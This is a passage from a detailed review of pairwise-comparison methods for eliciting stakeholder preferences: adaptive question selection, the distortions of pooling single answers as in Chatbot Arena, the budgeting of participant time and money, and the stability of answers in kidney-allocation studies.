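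A published set of judgments about seven drinks shows how ALEC works. The first six comparisons link all the drinks and put water first. ALEC then asks how water compares with tea, which lowers the bound on the probability that water isn't the best from 35% to 14%, and how it compares with beer, which lowers the bound to 5%. Under a stopping rule that requires 90% confidence in the exact winner, water wins after eight of the 21 possible comparisons.

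The researchers tested the 5% rule in simulations with 11 and 15 options. It saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons it was allowed, or 8% to 24% of all the comparisons including the starting ones. The results for 15 options show how strongly the saving depends on noise:

| Typical error in one judgment | Average comparisons (limit 45) | Runs that met the stopping rule | Of those, runs where the loss exceeded 5% |
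|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.16 | 35 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Factor of 1.35 | 39 | 49% | 3.5% |
| Factor of 1.65 | 42 | 28% | 9.5% |

Most of the saving comes from simply limiting the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, ALEC found the best of 15 options in 65% to 86% of runs, depending on the noise, compared with 68% to 86% with all 105. With 15 options and only eight additional questions, re-ranking the options after every answer raised the success rate by about four percentage points over keeping the initial order. With seven options, re-ranking made almost no difference, so an adaptive method adds little for a short list.

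The stopping rule assumes independent errors and requires a prior guess at their size. When the researchers made that guess too optimistic and the judgments were very noisy, the loss exceeded 5% in about 17% of the runs that met the rule, rather than the intended maximum of 10%. A cautious guess adds a few questions. Anyone who reports such results should also say whether each session met the rule or ran out of questions, because in the noisiest runs most sessions ran out.

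### When random questions do as well

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violate the assumptions behind adaptive methods. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers fitted a linear model to the answers and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods, a Bayesian one and one that always asked about the pair the current model rated closest.

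In one set of simulations, each person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people dropped all but one attribute, others began to consider more attributes, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five attributes, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 answers of the change. With ten attributes and a late or drastic change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

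If a person changes their mind partway through, their early answers distort any model fitted to all the answers, whether the questions were random or adaptive. With adaptive questions, the early answers also determine which questions come next, so the algorithm may keep refining a trade-off that the person no longer makes.

Using the wrong kind of model causes similar problems. In another set of simulations, the simulated people used short decision trees, let one attribute affect the importance of another, or relied on attributes missing from the model. Adaptive questions kept an advantage when the mismatch was small, such as a few interactions among many attributes. When it was large, predictions of new answers were about as accurate with adaptive questions as with random ones, and sometimes less accurate for decision trees with few attributes.

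Choosing questions adaptively can also hide a rule that the model doesn't allow for. Suppose a stakeholder follows the first section's rule of choosing the poorer charity unless the drive exceeds 45 minutes. A method that assumes a linear utility will mostly ask about pairs that seem evenly matched under its current estimate, so it may rarely show a drive longer than 45 minutes. The researcher then has too few relevant answers to find the rule later by fitting a better model. Random questions would at least include some long drives.

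Noise did less damage than either of these problems, as long as it affected only the answers and not the weights behind them. When utilities stayed fixed and errors were most common in close calls, the Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels, and was ahead after about 20 comparisons. The method that asked about the closest pair lost its advantage as noise grew. When the simulated people instead drew slightly different weights for every question, neither adaptive method helped much unless the variation was small.

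These results all come from simulations, in which the researchers chose the size of the shifts. By contrast, real people in the field test on COVID-19 policies still preferred the adaptive recommendation more often, despite any instability. But participants in that test answered only ten adaptive questions and judged only the final recommendation, so the simulations are more relevant to a long session meant to recover someone's weights.

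### Safeguards for an adaptive session

The designer can easily guard against several of these failures by setting aside some questions. In a session of 50 comparisons, a reasonable division would be five practice questions, 30 adaptive ones, ten random ones scattered throughout, and five repeats of early questions near the end, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgment.

The practice questions let people form a view before their answers start to affect the algorithm. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some initial answers or giving older answers less weight, which has the same purpose. The repeated questions show whether someone has changed their mind. If the person answers two or three of the five differently the second time, the researcher should ask why before trusting the fit, and may need to refit the model to the later answers alone.

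The researcher should fit the model without the answers to the random questions, then use them to test it on pairs that the algorithm didn't choose. Ten answers are too few to judge one person's model, because an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling the answers across 26 people, as in the heart study, would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. The pattern of errors may be more useful than the total. If the model fails mainly on long drives, people are probably using a cutoff, and the researcher should try a decision tree or a formula with interactions. Keswani and colleagues also propose letting the algorithm consider such models from the start, though they note that this makes it harder to choose questions efficiently.

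The algorithm should suit the purpose. A method based on regret or on finding the best option suits a single decision among a few known policies, and it can stop early. Ranking new cases for years requires the weights, and a Bayesian method with a cautious error rate is the safer way to get them because it can recover from a bad answer. With ten or more attributes and participants who are new to the subject, the simulations give little reason to expect any gain, and a fixed or random set of questions is simpler to run and explain. A designer who is unsure can copy the COVID-19 study with a few dozen people, asking each of them both kinds of question and then letting them choose between the two recommendations.

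## Can a few answers from each of many people describe the group?

The methods described so far spend dozens of questions on each person. A designer who wants one policy for a whole group could instead ask thousands of people one question each and fit a single model to all the answers. Nobody gets tired, the sample can be broad, and the researcher need not track who said what. Developers of language models often work this way. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, or fewer than three each, according to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

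Pooled pairwise answers show how often people prefer one option to another, but not how much each person stands to gain or lose. They can therefore lead to the wrong choice, no matter how many people answer.

### How pooling picks the wrong option

Suppose a food charity is choosing between delivery policies A and B. Two out of every three stakeholders slightly prefer A, by 0.2 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The third would lose a regular delivery under A and prefers B by 0.6. On average, B is better by (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.07.

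People answer noisily, following a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies each utility gap by β = 10. Someone who prefers A by 0.2 picks it 88% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 0.6 picks A only 0.25% of the time. A therefore wins about 59% of single comparisons, although B has the higher average utility. Asking more people makes this mistake more likely. A gets a majority about 96% of the time with 101 people and almost always with 1,000.

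Changing how much the third person cares has almost no effect on the pooled result:

| Third person's preference for B | Better policy on average | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, by 0.03 | 60.3% |
| 0.4 | neither | 59.3% |
| 0.6 | B, by 0.07 | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | B, by 0.20 | 58.7% |

Once a person almost always picks B, caring more about it can hardly change their answers.

Fitted weights have the same problem. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers. If the differences between the options follow a normal distribution, the fit is a weighted average of people's individual weights, with a smaller multiplier for people whose answers are more predictable. Suppose one person's utility gaps, after multiplying by β, have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have one of 10. The second person should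 count ten times as much in the average utility, but counts only about twice as much in the pooled fit.

One answer from each person is enough to rank the options correctly if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an option more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. In every pair, the majority then favors the option with the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues rely on this in their sign estimator, which selects the utility function that agrees with the most individual answers. In a simulation with AI personas modeled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the group's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

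The delivery example isn't symmetric, because the person who prefers B is twice as far from the average as the other two are. Allocation decisions will often be asymmetric too, since a policy can matter a lot to a few people and very little to everyone else.

### Why a better formula can't fix it

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that no method can reliably find the best option from one comparison per person, even with unlimited people. Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. In one example with β = 10, about 9% of people value a special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 91% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.02. Answers then split exactly 50:50 on every pair of options, so they can't be used to identify the special option. Yet its average utility is 0.09, about five times that of any other option.

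In general, when there are many options, the best one can have

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times the average utility of whatever the method chooses. This is half the limit given earlier for the Borda rule.

A second answer from each person helps only if the method links it to that person's first. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many answers people give, the same limit applies to any rule that avoids favoring an option that loses to every other option by a majority. Most familiar voting rules, including Borda, meet this condition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that standard language-model training in effect follows the Borda count when people disagree, because anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward.

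"Best" here means highest average utility, and not everyone accepts that standard. Someone who believes in majority rule would choose policy A and not consider it a mistake. But a designer who pools single answers adopts something close to majority rule, perhaps without intending to.

### Repeating the question

Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person must repeat the same comparison before a researcher can rank options by average utility. Their options are language models, and the repeats come from one person judging one task. Let p be the probability that this person picks A. One answer from each of many people reveals only the average of p. Two answers also reveal how often the same person picks A twice, which gives the average of p², and d answers give the averages up to p^d. These are useful because a person's utility gap is a sum of such powers:

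u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each extra repeat adds one more term of the sum.

A naive method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limits the estimates to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages them. The limits introduce a bias. If someone's true gap is 1, the method lowers overestimates to 1 but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the average is too low by an amount on the order of 1/√d. The method can need a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ² to rank two options whose average utilities differ by Δ.

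Better methods need on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. One estimates the first d terms of the sum and ignores the rest, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the worst case. But a randomized version keeps the average number of repeats roughly constant however small Δ is. It draws a random number of repeats for each person, usually one or two, and gives the later terms extra weight to make up for the people who stopped before reaching them.

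In a simulated population with strong disagreement, these were the smallest numbers of repeats that worked among those tested, given unlimited people:

| Smallest gap, Δ | Naive method | First d terms | Randomized method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

The number of people needed is still very large. In a population based on Chatbot Arena votes, with Δ = 0.005 and up to 32 repeats, the first-d-terms method ranked five models correctly 60% of the time with 100,000 combinations of person and task, compared with 9% for the randomized method. No stakeholder panel is that large, although the gaps between policies may be much bigger than those between the models.

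The table also depends on β = 1, at which even people with the strongest possible preference contradict it 27% of the time. In the delivery example β = 10, and the first-d-terms method keeps ranking A first until each person has answered the same question 33 times. A person who prefers B by 0.6 picks A only about once in 400 answers, and the strength of the preference can be estimated only from how often that happens. Someone who prefers B by 0.6 has a 95% chance of answering B twenty times in a row, but someone who prefers it by only 0.3 still has a 38% chance, and at 0.3 A would be the better policy.

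Real people may not provide even this evidence, because the method needs repeated answers to be independent. A person may give the same answer every time, for instance because they remember it, and the repeats then add no information.

Using noise to measure how much people care has a deeper problem. These methods assume that β is the same for everyone, but the scale of a fitted utility also reflects how consistently a person answers, as the first section explained. The average therefore gives extra influence to people who answer carefully, which few designers would defend as a principle.

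### Learning from trade-offs

Trade-offs can also show how much someone cares about an attribute, because people will give up more of other things for an attribute they care about more. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show how much a few such answers per person can reveal. They assume that everyone has a linear utility and that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. The researcher can ask about any trade-off between the attributes, and draws both the people and the questions at random from a very large supply.

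Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to recover the group's average weights. Each answer can be drawn as an arrow of fixed length pointing from the rejected option toward the chosen one. If one person answered every possible question, their average arrow would point in the direction of their weights, and its length would be the same for every person. Averaging one arrow from each of many people therefore gives the group's average weights, up to a known constant. For six weights and answers without noise, the variance of the arrows implies that between 3,000 and 3,500 people are needed for a typical error of 0.05.

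This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because fixing the size of everyone's weights rules out the hidden minority they describe. Everyone is assumed to care equally overall and to differ only in how they divide their concern among the attributes. That assumption is an ethical choice about how much each person should count, much like giving everyone one vote, and the answers can't show whether it is right. The method also needs questions about every possible trade-off, which are easier to write for imaginary options than for real ones, as with the halving search.

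Asking each person one question cannot show how much people's weights vary around the average. If half the group has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every question splits 50:50, whatever the weights are. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person two different questions reveals the variation, because the researcher can see which answers tend to occur together. The number of people needed grows with the number of attributes and the required precision at about the same rate as for estimating the average.

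Asking each person two questions can in principle reveal the complete distribution of weights in the population, but in practice that would take far too many people. The number of people known to be enough to measure how lopsided the distribution of six weights is includes a factor of 6² = 36 if each person answers three questions, but 7¹¹, or about 2 billion, if each answers two. These are upper limits, and a better method might need fewer people.

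### Is the group divided?

An even split between two options can mean that everyone is unsure, that two camps firmly disagree, or that most people see no difference and picked one because they had to. Each case calls for a different response. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between these cases, but that two additions to the survey make it possible to tell them apart.

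The first addition is to ask some people the same question twice. In the delivery example, two different people disagree 48% of the time, but the same person contradicts their earlier answer 14% of the time. The 34-point difference comes entirely from lasting differences between people. If everyone had the same 59% tendency to pick A, both figures would be 48%. The second addition is an "undecided" button like the one described earlier, which shows how many of the forced choices were really ties.

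Memory also affects this test. People who repeat their first answer from memory never contradict themselves, so a group that is merely unsure can look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. The researcher should put plenty of other questions between the repeats.

With more answers per person, the researcher can better estimate how the group is divided. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) estimates how the probability of answering "yes" is distributed across many people who each give t independent yes/no answers. When people far outnumber the answers each gives, the smallest achievable error is on the order of 1/t. Going from two answers to ten therefore cuts the error to about a fifth, while adding more people eventually stops helping.

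Asking about a third option can also expose a division without repeating any questions. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations. In one, all six rankings of options A, B and C are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, but B is the favorite of a third of the first and of nobody in the second.

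Two linked comparisons, A against B and then the winner against C, are enough to find a person's favorite of three options. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that two standard measures of how divisive an option is require this information about triples. Pairs are enough if everyone's preferences follow a single known scale, such as left to right in politics, and each person likes options less the further those options are from their favorite point. Pairs are also enough if people share the same utilities and differ only by a standard kind of noise, but in that case the group isn't divided into camps.

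### More people or more questions each?

In theory, asking more people improves the estimate of an average more than asking each person more questions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the gap between a model's error on the collected answers and its error in the whole population. For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest when each answer comes from a different person. With a fixed number of people, some uncertainty remains however many questions each one answers, because other people might have answered differently.

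A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.16, as one did in the heart study, and that 40 answers measure one person's weight with a typical error of 0.05. The designer can afford 1,000 answers:

| People × questions each | Typical error in the group's average weight | Typical error in one person's weight |
|---|---|---|
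| 1,000 × 1 | 0.011 | 0.32 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 25 × 40 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

The heart study was close to the last row. The first row gives the best estimate of the average if pooled answers are right on average, but the delivery example shows that they may not be. There is little reason to ask each person only one question, because moving to two barely reduces precision and lets the researcher measure how much people differ.

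For other goals, it is better to ask each person more questions. A system that models each participant separately, like the one for food donations, needs dozens of answers from each. Barreto and colleagues reduce that number by first learning from the whole group which features matter to people. A new person's answers then only have to determine the weight of each feature, which still takes several answers.

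Longer sessions are also more efficient for measuring disagreement in detail, because a consistent ranking shows a person's preferences among many sets of options at once. By the formula of Ouaguenouni and colleagues, a study would need about 230,000 people making two comparisons each to estimate the share of people who favor each option in all 120 triples of ten options, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If people rank all ten options instead, about 1,900 are enough. Each must make at least 22 comparisons, but the total falls from 460,000 to about 42,000. This assumes that people make no errors.

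A designer who has a budget of 1,000 answers and wants to both estimate the average weight and check for division could reasonably ask 300 people three different questions each, then have 50 of them answer two of their questions again. The error in the average weight would be about 0.014, and 100 repeated answers are enough to tell a self-contradiction rate of 14% from one of 48%. If a small group has much more at stake than everyone else, the designer should also recruit extra members of that group and report their answers separately, since the pooled result could hide them completely.

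## What do comparisons cost in time, money and effort?

Fifty comparisons can take someone seven minutes or more than an hour, depending on what they have to look at for each one. Answering is often a small part of the total time, money and effort. Somebody also has to recruit the participants, choose and explain the attributes, write the questions, check the answers and replace people who quit. Robertson et al. treat cost as one of three basic properties of any format in which people state preferences. Their study of school assignment draws on interviews with parents and with the district, school and nonprofit staff who helped them enroll. The time those staff spend helping is part of the total too.

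### Seconds per answer

Short written profiles are the quickest to compare. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people recruited online which of two patients should get a kidney. In its larger study, which gave five facts about each patient, people took 7.5 to 9.8 seconds on average, depending on the question. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) had Montréal residents compare AI-generated images of public spaces on up to three criteria at a time. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) showed videos of an assistive robot to ten people with paralysis, who completed about 41 comparisons in half an hour.

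| Study | What people compared | Time per answer | Time for 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Two short patient profiles | 8–10 seconds | 6–8 minutes |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Two images, up to three ratings | 17–19 seconds (planned) | 14–16 minutes |
| Shankar and colleagues | Videos of a robot | 44 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues | Two charities, while thinking aloud | 72–90 seconds at most | 60–75 minutes |

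These times are only roughly comparable. The food-donation figure is an upper limit because the one-hour session included a short interview. The kidney times come from six questions that each participant saw up to 20 times over two weeks, so someone seeing them for the first time might well be slower. The figure for images comes from the researchers' instructions, which allowed 25 minutes for 90 comparisons and about four hours for 750.

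Difficult questions take longer to answer. The three kidney questions that divided participants took 9.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 for the three on which nearly everyone agreed. Adaptive methods tend to ask about close calls, so they may reduce the total time by less than they reduce the number of questions. If adaptive questions also took a quarter longer, 40 of them would take as long as 50 random ones. This estimate is rough at best, because a question that divides a group can still be easy for each person in it.

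### Why the number of questions doesn't measure burden

*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,510 US professors about where they would like to publish. Respondents listed the journals and other outlets that interested them, then compared pairs from their own list, 46 on average. The researchers fitted a ranking to each person's answers. Only 3.3% of the comparisons conflicted with that person's ranking, and 56% of respondents had no conflicts. Fitting the ranking to the same answers reduces the number of conflicts, but the results give little sign that 46 comparisons were too many.

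Shankar and colleagues report severe fatigue among the people in the robot study, who answered slightly fewer questions than the professors. One participant was still so tired afterwards that the next task, which took most people about six minutes, also seemed effortful and frustrating. The professors were choosing between familiar names they had picked themselves, whereas the robot study's participants had to watch videos, remember them and respond, and many had severe physical impairments.

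A choice between two patients may take under ten seconds and still be upsetting, so time alone doesn't measure burden. Researchers can ask about burden directly. Shankar and colleagues did this with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

People may also give worse answers at the start of a session than in the middle. Some participants in the food study felt they had applied their own rules inconsistently, particularly in the first few questions. If answers improve as people learn the task and get worse as they tire, a single accuracy figure for the whole session will not show either change.

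A researcher can check for fatigue by comparing accuracy on random test questions placed early and late in the session. Adaptive questions don't work for this because they tend to get harder as the model improves, so accuracy would fall even if nobody were tired. The researcher needs about 250 test answers from each end of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 85% to 75%. With 30 participants, each person would have to answer eight or nine test questions at each end, so a small study can detect only a large decline.

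### What 42,235 comparisons took

In the Montréal project, Mushkani and colleagues set out to train an image generator to depict public spaces that residents would find inclusive. Eighteen residents supplied 42,235 comparisons. The researchers removed quality-control questions and incomplete submissions, about 16% of the total, and used the remaining 35,510 for training.

Mushkani and colleagues asked each resident for 750 comparisons in every two-week batch, with a limit of 90 per sitting, so meeting the target took at least nine sittings. The 18 residents made 42,235 comparisons in total, which is about 2,350 each, or just over three full batches. Five full batches would have produced 67,500 comparisons, and the four listed in the paper's appendix would have produced 54,000. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that 750 was a target that many residents missed.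 At the planned pace, 42,235 comparisons would take 200 to 225 hours, or 11 to 12.5 hours per person.

An early version of the screen asked people to rate both images on all six of the project's criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They found this difficult and felt they were making little progress. The six sliders also left less room for the images, which made details of the spaces harder to judge. Mushkani (2026) later reported in *The urban right to AI* that showing all six criteria also increased cognitive fatigue. The final version showed three criteria, chosen at random for each pair.

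This change made each screen easier but halved the number of ratings it could provide. Covering all six criteria for one pair of images would now take at least two screens. A researcher who wants the same number of ratings per criterion has to show twice as many screens and hope that the simpler ones take less time and produce better answers.

The residents also spent some of their effort on neutral answers, which the training method couldn't use because it needed a winner for each pair. In a later test of the trained model, 1,100 of 2,100 answers were neutral. Mushkani argues that neutral answers are still useful to planners, because they can show that a criterion is hard to see in a picture or that both designs are acceptable.

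Images based on descriptions that residents had helped write drew fewer neutral answers than images based on descriptions written by a language model. The researchers also generated up to 20 images for each description and kept the four that differed most, because early users had trouble telling the images apart. Spending time preparing questions can therefore spare participants from answering uninformative ones.

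The 200-odd hours of answering do not include the preparation. Over two years, the team contacted 100 community organizations, worked with 30 of them, and held eleven workshops and 34 interviews. Participants named 634 qualities of inclusive public space, which the team and the residents reduced to six criteria. In one workshop, 24 people wrote 440 descriptions of imaginary places. The team also built its own website for the comparisons.

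For all that effort, the dataset still describes the views of only 18 people.

### Who drops out

In the heart study, people who quit did so after 8.3 questions on average, while those who finished answered about 50, including the ten test questions. Fatigue is unlikely to explain quitting that early. More likely, the six statistics for each policy confused people, they disliked the task, or they weren't interested enough to continue. Cutting the session from 50 questions to 40 would probably keep few of them, but a clearer introduction might keep more.

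Eight people left the food study, all between sessions and for practical reasons. The model fitted to each person's answers predicted that person's held-out first-session answers with 82% accuracy on average, so there is no sign that they answered carelessly. Discarding their answers would have removed useful evidence and most of the donors.

Dropout can change whose values the model represents. Suppose a researcher recruits 23 busy charity staff and 23 other people, and 12 of the staff quit but only four of the others do. Charity staff then make up 11 of the 30 who finish, or 37% instead of half. The researcher can give those 11 more weight, but this won't correct the result if the 12 who left had different values from the 11 who stayed.

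Asking a few background questions at the start of the session, rather than at the end, lets the researcher compare the people who quit with those who finish. Saving each answer as the participant gives it also lets the researcher use partial sessions in a model of the group.

New recruits may differ from the people they replace. Two Montréal residents joined after the workshops that had settled the six criteria. Most participants somewhat preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, but these two showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to show that missing the workshops caused the difference, but researchers should still give replacements the same introduction as everyone else.

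### A worked budget

Thirty people who each answer 50 comparisons at one minute apiece spend 25 hours in total. Adding 20% for repeated questions and attention checks brings this to 30 hours. Lee and colleagues offered their participants $10 an hour, and at that rate the 30 hours cost $300. For clinicians at an assumed $150 an hour, the same 30 hours cost $4,500.

The pay per answer depends on how long the answer takes. At $10 an hour, a one-minute answer costs 17 cents and a nine-second answer costs 2.5 cents. The price per answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the pay is fair. Ten cents an answer amounts to $40 an hour for patient profiles that take nine seconds, but only $4.50 an hour for charity comparisons that take 80 seconds.

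The fuller budget in the table below assumes that 46 people start and 30 finish, the same completion rate as in the food study. The 16 who quit each hear a 15-minute explanation and answer eight questions first. The budget also allows half an hour of staff time to recruit each person, which may be optimistic, since Kim and colleagues describe finding and engaging stakeholders as a continuing practical challenge.

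| Item | Assumption | Participant hours | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 30 people, 50 one-minute questions | 25 | |
| Repeats and checks | 20% more questions | 5 | |
| Explanation | 15 minutes for each of the 30 | 7.5 | |
| People who quit | 16 people, 23 minutes each | 6 | |
| Recruitment | 46 people, 30 minutes each | | 23 |
| Running the sessions | One staff member with each participant | | 43.5 |
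| Building and testing the questions | Two weeks for one person | | 80 |
| **Total** | | **43.5** | **146.5** |

If staff cost $40 an hour, the whole exercise costs about $6,300 with participants at $10 an hour and $12,400 with clinicians at $150 an hour. Halving the number of comparisons would save 15 participant hours and 15 staff hours, which is only 12% of the cheaper budget and 23% of the more expensive one. With participants at $10 an hour, running the exercise online without a staff member present would save more, but nobody would be there to notice confusion or hear people's reasons.

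Checks take participants' time and can also lead researchers to discard answers. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues used 12 of the 60 questions in each session for repeated cases and two for attention checks. They discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and excluded participants who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers requested. A budget should therefore allow for answers that the researcher pays for but can't use.

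Staff time rises quickly when participants also help design the system. Each person who finished the food study spent about four to four and a half hours in individual sessions, including less than an hour on the first set of comparisons. For the 15 finishers, that comes to at least 60 hours of researcher time. The team also recorded and transcribed the interviews, and two researchers read and coded all the transcripts.

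### Fixed costs and the number of people

The previous section showed that 1,000 answers give the best estimate of a group's average when each comes from a different person. That calculation left out the time it takes to recruit each person and explain the task. If this takes 45 minutes per person, as in the budget above, 1,000 people answering one question each need 767 hours of participant and staff time, while 25 people answering 40 questions each need only 35 hours.

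For a fixed amount of time, the number of questions per person that gives the most precise average is

k = (s / v) × √(F / c)

where s is the typical error in a weight estimated from one answer, v is the standard deviation of the weight between people, F is the fixed time per person and c is the time per answer. The previous section's figures imply that s is 0.32 and v is 0.16. With F at 45 minutes and c at one minute, the best number is about 13. The table compares this with two alternatives that take about the same 35 hours:

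| Questions each | People | Typical error in the group's average weight | Typical error in one person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.052 | 0.32 |
| 13 | 36 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.034 | 0.05 |

Asking each person 40 questions is nearly as good for the average and much better for individual models. If recruitment and explanation take only two minutes, as they might on a website for paid tasks, the best number of questions per person falls to about three.

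The same formula works with money instead of time. At the budget's pay rates, the best number of questions per person in an online exercise is about 23 for participants paid $10 an hour and nine or ten for clinicians paid $150 an hour. Clinicians' answers are expensive compared with the staff time needed to recruit another clinician, so it is cheaper to recruit more clinicians and ask each one fewer questions. In practice, the study may run out of willing clinicians before it runs out of money.

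## How stable and unbiased are the answers?

Researchers can't tell from a single session whether people would answer the same way a week later. On close questions about kidney patients, people contradict themselves often enough to limit how well any model can predict their answers. Other distortions push answers in a consistent direction, and some of these don't shrink when researchers ask more questions of the same kind.

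### The same questions over two weeks

The previous section gave timings for the larger of two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked everyone to complete ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. The first study described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and past crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

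The researchers repeated six questions in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. Each time, they switched the patients' sides and reordered the facts so that people would be less likely to recognize the questions. After the exclusions described earlier, the results cover 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

Response stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match the option they chose more often. It ranges from 50% to 100%.

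| Repeated questions | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study: three easy | 99% or more | 99% |
| First study: two less divisive than intended | 92% | 94–95% |
| First study: one controversial | 59% | 90% |
| Second study: three easy | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Second study: three controversial | 53–72% | 86–88% |

On the controversial questions, 10–14% of answers went against the person's usual choice, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%. Two answers by the same person to the same controversial question would differ more often than that, about one time in five in the second study if we allow for variation between people.

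Some people's answers were much more stable than others'. On each controversial question in the second study, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer, while three or four had a stability below 60%. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated question.

### What makes an answer change

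Answers were least stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the controversial questions, this gap had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The researchers scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, so the correlation doesn't arise merely because inconsistent people get smaller fitted weights.

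The amount of information on the screen seems to matter less. The patients in one of the easy questions differed on all five facts, as they did in the three controversial questions, yet the stability of that easy question was 99%.

Haste doesn't explain much of the instability either. People took an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer, depending on the question, when they departed from their usual choice. In the second study, stability was 93.1% across all repeated questions and 92.1% when answers given in under nine seconds were excluded. Wrong clicks were probably rare, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

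*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with eight facts about each patient, found similar instability, averaging 6% to 20% depending on the question. Answers to questions with more trade-offs were less stable, and slower answers were again less stable. The results come from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, about a third of those who passed the attention checks. The people who left may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

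Adaptive methods tend to ask close questions, which is one reason why instability can cancel their advantage.

### Do people's values change, or only their answers?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For simulated people who applied a fixed list of rules without error, the figure was still only 88% to 89%, because 60 answers don't determine a model exactly even when they are all consistent.

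Models of two different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, and agreement between one person's sessions was only about six percentage points higher. This comparison exaggerates how unstable people's answers are, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise.

The researchers conclude that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. Their evidence allows a simpler explanation, because a person with fixed weights who makes random errors would also fall short of an error-free baseline.

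The order of someone's answers can help to tell the explanations apart. These are invented examples of ten answers to the same question:

| What happened | Answers in order | Stability | Answers to use in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An occasional slip | A A A B A A A A A A | 90% | all |
| A near tie | A B B A A B A B B A | 50% | all |
| A change of mind | A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | the later ones, if the person stands by them |
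| A preference formed during the exercise | A B A B B B B B B B | 80% | the settled ones |

The second and third rows have the same stability but need different treatment. If five As and five Bs came in random order, a clean split like the one in the third row would occur only 1 time in 126.

Real answers are harder to classify. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the 196 people with the more stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, in which case a researcher would want to discount the later answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them and stopped looking at the rest, which would make the later answers the better guide. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to ask participants why they used fewer facts.

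People can form preferences as they explain them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about three pairs of kidney patients, including two pairs from the earlier study that had produced many changed answers. While giving their reasons, four people changed their minds about whether a fact should count. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started to use them as a sign of quality of life.

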